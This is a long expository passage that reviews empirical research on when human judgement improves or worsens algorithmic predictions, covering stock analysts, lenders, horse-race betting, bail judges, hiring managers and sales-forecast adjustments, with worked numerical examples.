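Simona Abis studied US equity mutual funds between 2000 and 2017. According to the CFA Institute, she found that discretionary funds did better than quantitative ones during recessions but worse the rest of the time. This would make sense if human judgement works better than rules in unfamiliar conditions. But the US had only two recessions in those years, so there were few chances to see whether the pattern repeats.

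Neither comparison isolates the effect of overriding a model, because discretionary managers may use models heavily, and people design and revise the rules that systematic funds follow. Harvey found the boundary blurred when he tried to sort the funds. About half of his sample declared which kind they were, and his team searched those funds' descriptions for words that could be used to classify the rest. He recalls in Research Affiliates' *We are All Quants. The New Era of Systematic Investing* that "algorithmic" helped separate the two groups but, to the team's surprise, "quant" did not.

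The funds also hold different assets and attract different customers, so average returns cannot isolate the effect of overrides, even in a sample of thousands. To measure that effect, a fund would have to record what its model recommended, what the manager did instead and how both choices turned out. If a model picked 100 shares and the manager rejected five, the fund could compare the later returns of those five with the returns of their replacements.

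### Stock analysts against a machine

Stock analysts leave a better record of their judgements because they publish dated, numerical forecasts. In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2021) compared analysts' share-price forecasts with those of a machine-learning system. They chose prices because company managers can influence reported earnings, and often do so to meet analysts' forecasts. Their data covered 1996 to 2016 and contained 685,888 price forecasts by 10,287 analysts for 6,118 firms.

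The system used company accounts, the text of official filings, and data on the industry and the wider economy, but not analysts' forecasts. For each analyst's forecast, Cao and colleagues trained the system on data from the previous five years and gave it information available up to just before the date of the forecast. They then checked whether the system's prediction or the analyst's was closer to the actual price at the end of the year.

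The system was closer than the analysts 53.7 percent of the time, while an ordinary regression, the standard method for fitting a straight-line relationship, was closer only 19.3 percent of the time. How good the analysts look therefore depends on the model they are compared with. In a later version with data up to 2018, the system's share rose to 54.5 percent. Alpha Architect, an investment firm that summarised the published paper, reports that the system was closer just as often after the researchers corrected the analysts' forecasts for known biases, so excessive optimism alone does not explain the result.

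The margin warrants caution because Cao and colleagues write that they kept improving the system until they were confident that it could beat analysts as a group. Training on earlier years prevented the system from using future prices, but the researchers could still have chosen a design that happened to do well in the years they were studying. They also report that buying shares on which the system was more optimistic than the typical analyst, and betting against the others, would have earned an alpha of 0.84 to 0.92 percent a month, or 10 to 11 percent a year. The average hedge fund in Harvey's sample achieved far less with real money.

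The team then added the analysts' forecasts to the system's inputs. The combined system was closer than the analysts 57.3 percent of the time in the 2021 version and, according to IR Impact's *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (2023), 57.8 percent in a later one. More importantly, it beat the original system 54.8 percent of the time in the published paper. These percentages don't measure the size of errors, but Maryland Smith Research (2024) reports that the combination also avoided about 90 percent of the analysts' extreme errors and 40 percent of those that the system made alone.

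This is synergy, but no analyst adjusted the system's predictions. Software weighted each analyst's forecast based on past results, and could ignore forecasts that had not been useful. An analyst with the final say would have had to judge how much weight to give a forecast without help. The study shows that analysts' forecasts contained useful information that the system had missed, but not how well analysts would have adjusted its predictions.

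It is less clear what that information was. US rules generally forbid companies from telling analysts important facts before telling the public, so the researchers assume that analysts had no such private information. Analysts may have known an industry well enough to interpret a fact that was also in the system's data, which a better model could eventually learn to do. Or they may have used sources that the system lacked, such as conversations with suppliers.

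The study also suggests that analysts' performance depends heavily on access to data. Some investment data companies began selling information from outside the firms, such as satellite images of shops' car parks, at different times for different firms. After such data became available for a firm, the analysts who followed it improved relative to the researchers' system, which used more conventional sources. The gain was concentrated among analysts whose employers had hired people with AI skills. Those analysts probably had both private information and software to process it, so their improvement is weak evidence about unaided judgement.

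### Where analysts add most

Analysts working alone were most likely to beat the system on small firms, firms whose shares trade rarely, and firms with many intangible assets, such as brands and patents. They also did relatively well when an industry was in trouble. The system did better when there was a lot of public information. Analysts at large brokerages beat the system more often than those at small ones, perhaps because they were more able or had more research support.

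Analysts added most to the combined system in a somewhat different set of cases. In the 2021 version, their forecasts were most valuable for rarely traded shares, longer-range predictions and struggling industries. But they were also more valuable for firms with more tangible assets, the reverse of the result for analysts working alone. Analysts at small brokerages contributed about as much as those at large ones, and analysts' forecasts were no less valuable when there was a lot of public information. A person can therefore lose to a model more often in one group of cases and still improve it as much there as elsewhere.

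The results for particular kinds of firm are less certain than the overall gain. The summary of the 2021 version lists complex firms among those where the system had a greater advantage, but the summary of the January 2022 draft by Cao and colleagues gives analysts the advantage at complex firms with intangible assets. The finding for firms and industries in distress is more consistent, and it fits Abis's result for recessions. Maryland Smith Research gives the pandemic as an example, but the study's data end in 2018 and cannot show how analysts performed during it.

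Cao and colleagues attribute the analysts' advantage in cases of distress to the system's inability to reason about rare events. A model trained on the past five years of data may have no severe downturn to learn from. Analysts have few examples too, but they can think through what a bank's collapse would mean for its borrowers. The explanation is plausible for the methods used in 2021, which found patterns in past data. Systems that can reason about a written description of a new situation might narrow the gap.

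Ye made a similar comparison across many countries, which had adopted a common set of accounting rules, the International Financial Reporting Standards, at different times. Machines beat analysts less often after a country adopted the rules. This was unexpected, because the rules made company accounts more structured and easier to compare, which should have helped algorithms. Ye suggests that analysts were better at working out what the richer figures meant. Another possible explanation is that the change made older accounts a poorer guide to new ones, so models trained on the older accounts would do worse until they had enough new data.

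A person can improve an investor's results by making the investor more willing to follow good advice, as well as by making the advice more accurate. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, worked with a large European savings bank to compare investment advice from an AI system alone with advice over which a human banker had the final say. The banker's involvement did not make the advice worse. Customers were more willing to follow it, particularly for riskier investments, and they ended up better off as a result. A comparison of forecast errors would not have shown this benefit, because it did not come from improving the AI system's predictions.

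### Lenders who know their borrowers

An investor who thinks a company will do well must also ask whether its share price already reflects that view. A lender only needs to know whether the borrower is likely to repay, and on what terms the loan is worth making. If a supplier hears that a customer has lost its main contract, it can benefit from the news by reducing the customer's credit straight away, because traders have not already acted on the news and removed its value.

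Repayment gives lenders clear feedback, and the facts that make it more likely probably change more slowly than patterns in share prices. But a loan may take months or years to default, and lenders never find out whether the people they rejected would have repaid.

Costello, Down and Mehta (2020), in *Machine plus man*, tested what happens when lenders get more discretion over a model. The lenders decided each month how much trade credit (buying now and paying later) to offer business customers. They used credit scores from an outside company's model. The researchers worked with that company to add a slider to its software that let lenders bring their own judgement into the score. According to an earlier draft of the paper, they gave the slider to only a randomly chosen half of the lenders.

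According to Sutherland (2021), in *Technology is changing lending*, the slider led lenders to depart from the amount of credit that the model recommended. Larger falls in late payment and larger orders from customers followed those departures. Improvement in both suggests that lenders offered more credit to reliable customers and less to risky ones, because cutting everyone's credit could reduce late payments but would probably lose sales.

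Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a comparison of funds. But lenders without the slider also made their own decisions, using the score as only one input, so the experiment compared two ways for people to use a model. It had no group in which the model decided alone, so it cannot show synergy by itself. The slider may also have worked partly by making lenders think harder about each customer. The researchers could have separated this effect from that of lenders' private information by asking another group to review every score carefully without being able to change it.

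*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examines what loan officers know, using records from a company in Zhejiang province, China, that lends to small businesses, typically a few hundred thousand yuan at a time. Loan officers made all the decisions from 2016 to 2020. An AI model then made them until mid-2023, when the company brought back loan officers, who could see the model's recommendations when deciding.

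The officers' comments on applications recorded some of the soft information they used, meaning facts that are hard to express as numbers. An officer might note that a borrower's family would help with repayments, or that a lawsuit or an odd movement of cash had a harmless explanation. The more soft information officers used, the more they raised profits above what the AI recommendations alone would have earned. They raised profits less when their own interests conflicted with the company's.

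This supports the view that private information matters more than noise. But the three periods are hard to compare because the company did not choose them at random and the Chinese economy changed between them. The company's officers may also have used the most soft information on applications that were already easier to improve.

Discretion also has drawbacks. Slides for *Rise of the Machines*, a study of automated lending at a large US car lender, cite earlier research on both its benefits and its risks. Human underwriters can consider details that matter when a borrower has little credit history, but loan officers may also have an incentive to manipulate recorded facts to get an application approved. For example, a borrower's explanation for missed payments could be valuable private information, but an officer who earns a commission on each loan could use it as an excuse to approve the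 application.

Tian Lu found in a field experiment, described in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), that loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when he encouraged them to question AI recommendations instead of accepting them automatically. This is more evidence that human judgement can improve lending decisions made with a model. But encouraging scepticism should help only if people's reasons for disagreeing are better than chance, and a share trader who questioned every forecast would usually have no such reasons.

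### Horse races, where noisy results arrive at once

Investors face both noise and slow feedback, so we cannot tell from their results which does more damage. Horse racing separates the two, because the winner is hard to predict but everyone knows the result within minutes. If someone's forecasts had a correlation of only 0.1 with the results, it would take about 780 results to have a good chance of detecting it. Collecting that many would take 65 years at one forecast a month, but 98 days of racing at eight races a day.

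William Benter, who ran a betting syndicate in Hong Kong, built a model for these conditions and explained it in *Computer Based Horse Race Handicapping and Wagering Systems* (2008). He reports significant profits over five years of real betting. He bet against the public, because the racecourse collected all the bets, kept a share and divided the rest among the winners. If 30 percent of the money was on a horse, the public in effect gave it a 30 percent chance of winning.

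Benter first estimated each horse's chances from facts such as its past performances. He then combined those estimates with the public odds. Doing this in two steps has an advantage, because the odds are such a strong predictor that they can hide the influence of other facts if one model has to weigh everything at once. The formula for the second step is

combined chance ∝ (model's chance)^α × (public's chance)^β

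where ∝ means "in proportion to". The combined chances in each race must add up to 1, and past races determine the weights α and β.

Suppose the model gives three horses chances of 50, 30 and 20 percent, the public gives them 30, 30 and 40 percent, and the racecourse keeps a fifth of all bets. If both weights are one half, the combined chances are about 40, 31 and 29 percent. A winning $1 bet on the first horse pays about $2.67, so a gambler who trusted the model alone would expect to get back $1.33 for each dollar bet. The combined estimate gives only $1.06, because the public's doubts about the horse are probably partly justified. A gambler using only the model would bet too much on this horse and would also bet on others that were likely to lose money.

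Benter judged a model by how much it improved on the public odds when he combined the two. A model could predict winners well and still be useless to a gambler if the public odds already reflected the same information.

The public's contribution is weaker support for one person's override of a model than it might suggest, because the odds combine many people's bets and some of their mistakes cancel out. If 100 equally weighted bettors each misjudged a horse's chances by about 10 percentage points, and their errors were independent, their average would be off by only about 1 point. If their errors had a correlation of 0.2, it would be off by about 4.6 points. The odds may also reflect bets by people with private information, such as someone who saw a horse limping that morning.

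Most people in the crowd never saw Benter's estimates, so they weren't adjusting them and couldn't count his evidence twice. The weights came from thousands of past results, so nobody had to decide on the spot how much to trust the crowd. A single gambler who raises a horse's estimated chances from 30 to 50 percent on a hunch has none of these advantages.

One person's observations could still improve a model of this kind. A member of a Hong Kong betting team improved its predictions by watching recordings of old races to find horses that would have won if others hadn't bumped or blocked them. He supplied information that the official results left out, much as the skilled case readers in Meehl's book supplied ratings for a formula. A syndicate could test an expert's hunches by recording them before each race and adding them to the formula as a third source. Within a few months, it would begin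 to see whether the hunches improved its predictions.

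## Judges and hiring managers who overrule risk and test scores

A judge who jails a defendant before trial never finds out whether that person would have stayed out of trouble, and a manager who rejects an applicant never sees them work. A gambler, by contrast, finds out which horse won even without betting on it. Because judges and managers see the outcomes of only some of their decisions, they could override a score for years without discovering that following it would have led to better results.

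### What a judge never finds out

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and jails the other 20 until trial. Twelve of the 80 commit a new offence or miss a court date, and the judge hears about them. But the judge can't tell whether 18 of the 20 people in jail would have done the same, or only one. A judge who jails too many people therefore gets no sign of it, and would hear about fewer failures by jailing even more.

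When the judge also has a risk score, only lenient overrides produce feedback. If the judge releases someone with a high score, we can see whether that person stays out of trouble. If the judge jails someone with a low score, we can't find out whether that person would have stayed out of trouble if released.

Judges can easily misread even the feedback on lenient overrides. Suppose a judge releases ten people whose scores put their chance of reoffending at 40 percent, and six of them do not reoffend. The judge may count those six as evidence against the score, even though six is the number the score predicted.

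Researchers have the same gap in their data. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records, but 20 of them have made threats that only the judge knows about. Half of those 20 would reoffend if released, compared with 10 percent of the others. The judge jails the 20, and 8 of the 80 released defendants reoffend. A researcher who sees only the records would conclude that everyone in the group has a 10 percent risk, and that releasing the other 20 would lead to 2 more offences, when it would actually lead to 10. This mistake makes an algorithm that would have released those 20 look better than it is.

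Randomly assigning cases to judges partly solves the problem. Strict and lenient judges then see similar defendants, so the lenient judges' results show what would have happened to some of the people the strict judges jailed. Suppose one judge releases 80 percent of defendants, and 12 percent of those released misbehave. Another releases 90 percent, and 13 percent of those released misbehave. Extending the trend suggests that 14 percent would misbehave if the court released everyone. The solution is only partial because there may be no judge who releases everyone, and the trend might not stay linear.

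### Bail decisions by algorithm in New York

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used differences between judges to study bail in New York City. They had records of about 758,000 defendants whom judges released or jailed between 2008 and 2013. They trained an algorithm on the outcomes of released defendants, using many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the trees before it. Their main measure of crime was failure to appear in court, the only risk that judges were supposed to consider under New York law.

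To avoid guessing what jailed defendants would have done, the team began with defendants whom the most lenient judges had released. The algorithm then picked the riskiest of them to jail until its jailing rate matched that of stricter judges. The team knew what all of them had done after release, so it could compare the algorithm's choices with the stricter judges' results.

One of their simulations suggested that the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime. But the judges never saw the algorithm's predictions, so the simulations can't show how well judges would have used them.

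### Judges who override a risk score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who did have a score. Their data cover 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report that recommended release or detention and gave two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. Judges usually decided from this report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. They overrode the recommendation in 18 percent of cases, jailing 12 percent of the people recommended for release and releasing 54 percent of those recommended for detention.

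Some judges override a risk score only because they are more lenient or stricter than whoever set its cut-off. To separate leniency from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's decisions with releases based on the score alone, at the same release rate. For a judge who released 85 percent of defendants, they estimated how many people would have misbehaved if the court had instead released the 85 percent with the lowest scores.

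By this measure, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the score and 10 percent did better. About 69 percent did worse than they would have by choosing at random, though the standard error is 14 points. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15 percent.

These results depend partly on how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, which nobody could observe. If the researchers had assumed only the best and then the worst about these defendants, the share of judges doing worse than the score could have been anywhere from 0 to 98 percent. They narrowed the range by using the near-random assignment of judges to shifts and extending a line, as in the example above. They estimated that 14.7 percent of all defendants would misbehave if the court released everyone.

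That estimate may be too low. The judges released 83 percent of defendants, and 15.9 percent of those released misbehaved. If 14.7 percent of all defendants would misbehave when released, then only about 9 percent of the jailed defendants would have done so, even though judges jailed people with the highest scores far more often than others. Raising the estimate by its standard error of 1 point raises the figure for jailed defendants to about 15 percent. But the main finding doesn't depend on extending the line all the way. When the researchers extended it only to the most lenient judge and used worst-case assumptions beyond that, at least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the score.

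A judge's performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for chance, so the differences between judges were not just luck. Years of experience made no detectable difference, which is what one would expect if the job doesn't teach judges which overrides are right. Neither did gender, race, political affiliation or a law degree. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges. For these comparisons, the better group included every judge with less than a 90 percent probability of doing worse than the score, so some of its members probably did do worse.

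The better judges overrode the score about as often as the others and for defendants with similar records. Their advantage seems to have come from how they used private information. Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted each group's decisions from the facts used in the risk score. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. Goldberg's old finding that a model of a clinician beats the clinician therefore held only for the weaker judges.

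The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address and too little to warnings that did predict misconduct. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, they rated race as more important than the better judges did, and mental health, drug use and ability to afford bail as less important. People's accounts of their own reasoning are not always reliable, but the judges' answers fit the court records.

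### A randomised trial of a risk score

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gives courts some reason for caution about letting a score decide, even if most judges do worse than the score. It tested the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used score based on age and eight facts about criminal history. Chance determined whether the judge received the score and a recommendation in each case. Kosuke Imai's team first analysed the trial in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues then used 1,891 first arrests to compare the judge alone, the judge with the score, and the score alone.

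Judges agreed with the recommendation in about 70 percent of cases when they didn't see it and 75 percent when they did. Their accuracy did not detectably change. A decision counted as correct if the judge set cash bail for someone who would have misbehaved without it, or released someone without cash bail who then behaved well.

The trial had no group in which the score alone decided, but the researchers could still calculate bounds on how well it would have done. The judge did not see the score in 943 cases. In 195 of these, the recommendation was cash bail but the judge released the defendant without it, so the outcome is known. In another 89, the recommendation was release but the judge set cash bail, so there is no record of what the defendant would have done if released without it.

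If a tenth of the 195 were later arrested for violence, following the recommendation would have corrected about 20 errors and introduced about 175. Even if following it had also corrected an error in each of the 89 cases with missing outcomes, it would have corrected only about 109 in total, so the score alone would still have made more errors than the judge.

Ben-Michael and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this reasoning. They found that using the score alone would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail and, when they counted only violent offences, a significantly higher error rate. For violent offences, the judge was better whenever they weighted an unnecessary bail order at least 0.35 times as heavily as a missed offence. The score was not clearly better at any weight they tried, from one hundredth to one hundred. The language model Llama 3, given the same facts,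 was also harsher and less accurate than the judges.

The trial and the bail study by Angelova and colleagues measured different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Only about 5 percent of the Dane County defendants were known to have committed a violent offence, so a court that never set cash bail would have made few errors by the trial's measure. That measure favours leniency, and the recommendations were harsher than the judges' decisions. Angelova and colleagues compared the judges with the score at the same release rate, so neither could do better just by being more lenient. The trial is evidence against automatically following these recommendations, but a score can rank defendants well even when its cut-off is badly chosen, so a county could keep the ranking and raise the cut-off for bail. The trial's researchers present their results as an illustration of their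 method because the data were incomplete.

In Utah, judges were harsher than the risk assessment. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of the same assessment with 9,855 first arrests, in which judges decided from paper files without a hearing. Judges who saw the recommendation set cash bail against a recommendation of release in 46 percent of all cases, and released people against the recommendation in about 6 percent.

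In deciding when to override the recommendation, the Utah judges tended to be stricter with people who turned out to be riskier. Among people recommended for release, 14.8 percent of those given cash bail were arrested or cited for a new offence within two years, compared with 11.8 percent of those released without it. Among people without that recommendation, the figures were 23.9 and 15.9 percent. These differences appeared even though some of those given bail spent time in jail. But bail itself may have changed how people behaved. The judges may also have relied on details of the criminal record that the yes-or-no recommendation left out, in which case a finer use of the same score might have done as well.

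### Overrides by other justice officials

Courts also use scores to predict reoffending when they sentence people or consider parole. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on these and pretrial scores. They found that judges often override the scores, that the scores have had at most modest effects on decisions, and that there is little evidence on when overrides help.

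The scores leave plenty of room for improvement in principle. A common measure of accuracy is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Random scores would achieve 0.5. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a range of 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial scores, and 0.57 to 0.75 in the larger studies of scores used in sentencing. If 15 percent of people reoffend and the scores are normally distributed, 0.70 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.26 with the outcome. Some of the remaining variation may depend on facts that an official could know.

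Officials other than judges may have those facts but use them mainly to argue for detention. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, pretrial officers could recommend an override with a supervisor's approval. They did so in about 8 percent of cases, and nearly always recommended detention. An officer might know that a defendant had threatened a witness, which could be a real broken-leg case. But if judges follow such advice, the defendant goes to jail and the officer never learns whether the threat was serious.

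### Managers who hire against a test

Managers who ignore a job test have a similar problem, because they see how long the people they hire stay but not how long rejected applicants would have stayed. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for low-skilled service jobs but still let managers hire whomever they wanted. According to an early abstract of the paper, the firms introduced the test at different times across 131 locations, and workers hired afterwards stayed about 15 percent longer.

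The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, with green the best. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception each time a manager hired a yellow applicant and left a green one unhired, or hired a red applicant ahead of a yellow or green one. They then divided the number of exceptions by the largest number possible with the same applicants and number of jobs. If three green and two yellow people apply for two jobs, a manager who hires both yellows has hired each of them over three greens, which makes six exceptions, the maximum. Hiring one green and one yellow makes two exceptions, a rate of one third. This adjustment matters because a manager with only green applicants can't make any exceptions.

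Managers who made more exceptions ended up with workers who left sooner, even when the researchers compared managers with similar applicants. If managers had mostly made exceptions for good reasons, those workers should have stayed longer. Some green applicants whom managers passed over got jobs at the same firms later, and they tended to stay longer than the people hired ahead of them. These later hires provide a little of the missing feedback, although applicants who were still available later may differ from those who had gone elsewhere.

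The firms did not choose at random which managers made exceptions, so something else about those managers might explain part of the result. The study also can't show that every exception was a mistake. In their later abstract, Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because of bias or error, not only because they know more. A firm that banned exceptions would probably gain on average, but it would lose any good hires that a few well-informed managers were making by overruling the test.

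### Why poor overrides persist

People may keep overriding a score even after it has proved better than they are. *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (ESMT Berlin, 2023) summarises a mathematical model of why this might happen, built by Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan. In the model, a person supervises a machine whose accuracy they don't know, and updates their trust in it whenever they see whether its advice was right. But their own decisions affect whether they see this. A doctor who rejects a recommended biopsy may never find out whether the patient had cancer, in which case the doctor's trust in the machine doesn't change.

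Someone who initially doubts the machine can then keep doubting it, because overriding it hides the evidence that would have changed their mind. This can happen even if they don't dislike machines.

Noise makes the problem worse. The average judge in the mid-Atlantic city decided about 610 cases in three and a half years, including roughly 50 lenient overrides with a visible result. At this rate, a judge whose overrides were right 55 percent of the time would need about 26 years to collect the roughly 400 results needed to distinguish that record from chance. Harsh overrides would not add to this total.

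People may also override a score even when they know it predicts better than they do. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) models workers who want their employer to think they are skilled. In the model, skilled workers predict better than the algorithm and less skilled workers predict worse. Workers know their own skill level, but the employer doesn't.

Suppose skilled workers are right 90 percent of the time, the algorithm 70 percent and less skilled workers 60 percent, with independent errors. When a less skilled worker disagrees with the algorithm, the worker is right only 39 percent of the time and should follow the algorithm. But if all less skilled workers did so, only skilled workers would override it, and less skilled workers would then start overriding it too, to appear skilled.

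In the model's equilibrium, a less skilled worker expects the same reputation from overriding the algorithm as from following it. With these numbers, less skilled workers override it in about 78 percent of disagreements, which lowers their accuracy from the algorithm's 70 percent to about 62 percent. Weitzner also shows that the problem grows as the algorithm becomes less accurate, partly because skilled workers then disagree with it more often, so an override looks more like a sign of skill. Concern for reputation could therefore make overrides more harmful in noisier tasks, even if noise had no effect on what people knew.

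The model fits a judge less well than it fits an analyst whose manager sees every forecast and result. When a judge jails someone, nobody can check the decision against what that person would have done if released. Judges may also worry more about blame than about seeming clever, which could make them follow a score more closely. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that recommendations to be lenient raised lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. The results are consistent with judges expecting less criticism when someone they released on official advice reoffends.

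The two explanations call for different remedies. If people can't see their mistakes, a court or firm could try to supply the missing results, for instance by deciding some borderline cases at random. If they override the scores to protect their reputations, more results might not help, and an employer would do better to reward them for accuracy and stop treating agreement with the algorithm as a sign of weakness.

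### Aims that the score leaves out

Judges and managers may also override a score because they care about something it doesn't predict. A manager might hire someone who is likely to leave sooner if they expect that person to be unusually productive. Hoffman and colleagues checked this at the firms that recorded output per hour, and concluded that managers were unlikely to be trading length of stay for better work. They could not check every quality a manager might value, such as being pleasant to colleagues.

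The objection is weaker for bail in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, because the law there allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Judges might still have cared more about violence than missed court dates, but the results were similar when the researchers counted only violent offences. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 percent of judges did worse than the score. Concern for racial fairness doesn't explain the weaker judges' results either, since the judges who were more accurate than the score also tended to be fairer. A judge could still have had another aim, such as keeping a parent with their children. That judge would be failing at the task the law had set, but not necessarily at predicting misconduct.

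Imai and colleagues point out that a risk score predicts what a person will do if released, but a judge also needs to know how much bail would change that. Suppose two defendants each have a 40 percent chance of reoffending. Cash bail would reduce the first person's chance to 10 percent and leave the second's unchanged. They have the same risk score, but the case for setting bail is much stronger for the first. A judge who can tell them apart has useful private information, but a study that checks only how well the judge predicts reoffending after release would not measure that information.

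The objection is strongest in sentencing, where judges may legitimately consider punishment and deterrence as well as future crime. A judge who gives a short sentence to someone with a high score may have misjudged the risk or may think the offence doesn't deserve a longer one. A record of who reoffended doesn't show which reason applied, so it can't alone show whether the override was a good decision.

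## Planners who adjust sales forecasts

Sales planners get much better feedback than judges do. Within a week or a month, they find out how much of a product customers bought, regardless of whether they changed the software's forecast. They also get information that isn't in past sales data, such as news of a coming promotion or the loss of a large customer. If frequent feedback and private information are enough to make human changes worthwhile, the benefit should be easy to find in planners' forecasts.

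The feedback has one flaw. If a planner cuts a forecast and the shop then orders too little, sales will be low partly because the shelves were empty, and the cut will look better than it was.

### Measuring what planners add

A manufacturer or retail chain may need forecasts for thousands of products. Software usually makes them from each product's past sales alone, often by exponential smoothing, an average that gives recent sales more weight. Planners then review the forecasts for important products, typically in a meeting with people from sales, marketing and production, and change any they think are wrong.

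*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) studied this routine at four companies, using more than 60,000 forecasts and the sales that followed. Three were manufacturers, of drugs, food and household cleaning products, and the fourth was a national retailer. The most detailed figures come from an earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006). The manufacturers forecast monthly and changed between 61 and 92 percent of the software's forecasts. The retailer forecast weekly and changed 14 percent in one group of products and 8 percent in another.

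Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, report that the drug company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of staff time.

To find out whether the adjustments improved accuracy, the researchers compared the software's forecast with the planner's final one for the same product and period. Companies use the term "forecast value added" for the difference in accuracy. The researchers measured each error as a percentage of actual sales, so a forecast of 120 when customers bought 100 has an error of 20 percent. The table gives median and mean errors, with the most extreme 2 percent of values left out of the means.

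| Forecasts that planners changed | Number | Mean error, software | Mean error, planner | Median error, software | Median error, planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, raised | 3,049 | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, lowered | 2,409 | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

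Lowering a forecast improved accuracy at both kinds of company. Raising one made the mean error worse at both, but the manufacturers' median error improved, which suggests that a minority of very bad increases caused most of the rise in the mean. Across all the manufacturers' adjustments, the mean error fell by 3.6 percentage points.

Fildes and Goodwin write that the manufacturers would have gained over 20 points if they had banned increases and kept the reductions. That figure seems to be the average gain on the reductions alone. The table implies that the average gain across all the forecasts the manufacturers' planners changed would have been about 9 points, which is still much more than 3.6.

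Percentage errors also exaggerate the contrast between increases and reductions. Forecasting 200 when customers buy 100 counts as a 100 percent error, but forecasting 100 when they buy 200 counts as only 50 percent. A planner who raises forecasts therefore risks a larger percentage error than one who lowers them. But the measure can't explain why planners so often raised forecasts that were already too high. At the manufacturers, 34 percent of increases were in the wrong direction, compared with 28 percent of reductions. At the retailer, the figures were 51 and 21 percent.

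The retailer's planners often raised a forecast, say from 500 to 550, because they wanted enough stock to cover an unusually busy week, and they still called the result a forecast. The new number was too high as an estimate of likely sales, but it might have been a sensible amount to order. We can't tell, because nobody at the company had worked out how much spare stock was worth holding. The manufacturers' results are better evidence of how well planners can predict sales.

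### Small changes and upward changes

In the 2009 study, small changes often made forecasts less accurate, while larger ones tended to help. Planners got the direction of small changes right less often. The manufacturers' planners got the direction right for 55 percent of increases that were smaller than usual for their company and 74 percent of larger increases. For reductions, the figures were 63 and 79 percent.

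Fildes and Goodwin think this is because making a large change takes courage. A planner who doubles a forecast will have to explain it if sales stay flat, so planners usually do this only when they have good information. They often make small changes to hedge against a rumour or to show that they are still doing their job. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts they discuss first, then get tired and accept the rest.

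Banning small changes can make forecasts less accurate. When the researchers cancelled the smallest half of the changes on a later set of sales, the mean error rose from 29.8 to 36.0 percent for the manufacturers' reductions and from 42.5 to 45.1 percent for their increases. Many of the small reductions had been in the right direction but hadn't gone far enough. The better argument against small changes is that most of them improve the forecast too little to justify the time spent on them.

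Upward changes have a different problem, which the researchers attribute to optimism. Planners raise forecasts for promotions and price cuts, which they hear about from sales and marketing colleagues who want the campaigns to succeed. The news behind a reduction, such as a cancelled order, may also be easier to quantify than news of a promotion. Increases can also be larger than reductions, because a forecast can't go below zero but has no upper limit. At the manufacturers, the average increase was 58 percent of the software's forecast, and the average reduction was 22 percent.

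Suppose software forecasts sales of 1,000 jars of coffee and a planner raises this to 1,400 because of a promotion. The change makes the forecast more accurate only if customers buy more than 1,200 jars, because sales must exceed the original forecast by more than half the adjustment. If they buy 1,150, the planner was right that the promotion would raise sales, but the error has grown from 150 jars to 250. Adding only 45 percent of the planner's increase would have given a forecast of 1,180, which is off by 30.

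### Correcting the planners' changes

The 45 percent in that example comes from the manufacturers' data. Fildes and colleagues estimated how much of each change a company should have applied. They fitted a formula that predicts sales from the software's forecast and the planner's change, each with its own weight. They did this separately for increases and reductions. If the planners' changes had been exactly the right size, both weights would have been 1.

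The best weight was 0.45 for the manufacturers' increases and 0.99 for their reductions, so it was best to keep almost all of each reduction. For the retailer, the best weight was 0.27 for increases and 0.62 for reductions. The half-the-adjustment rule concerns squared errors, but it matches the percentage errors in the table above. Increases had weights below one half and made the mean error worse, while reductions had weights above one half and improved it.

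The researchers then tested such corrections on later sales that they had not used to fit the formulas. They also tested a simpler rule that applied half of every change.

| Mean error on later sales | Software | Planner | Half of each change | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 32.3% | 42.5% | 38.1% | 32.9% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 52.6% | 29.8% | 49.3% | 28.6% |
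| Retailer, raised | 30.3% | 47.7% | 38.5% | 27.4% |
| Retailer, lowered | 35.2% | 23.6% | 27.8% | 18.9% |

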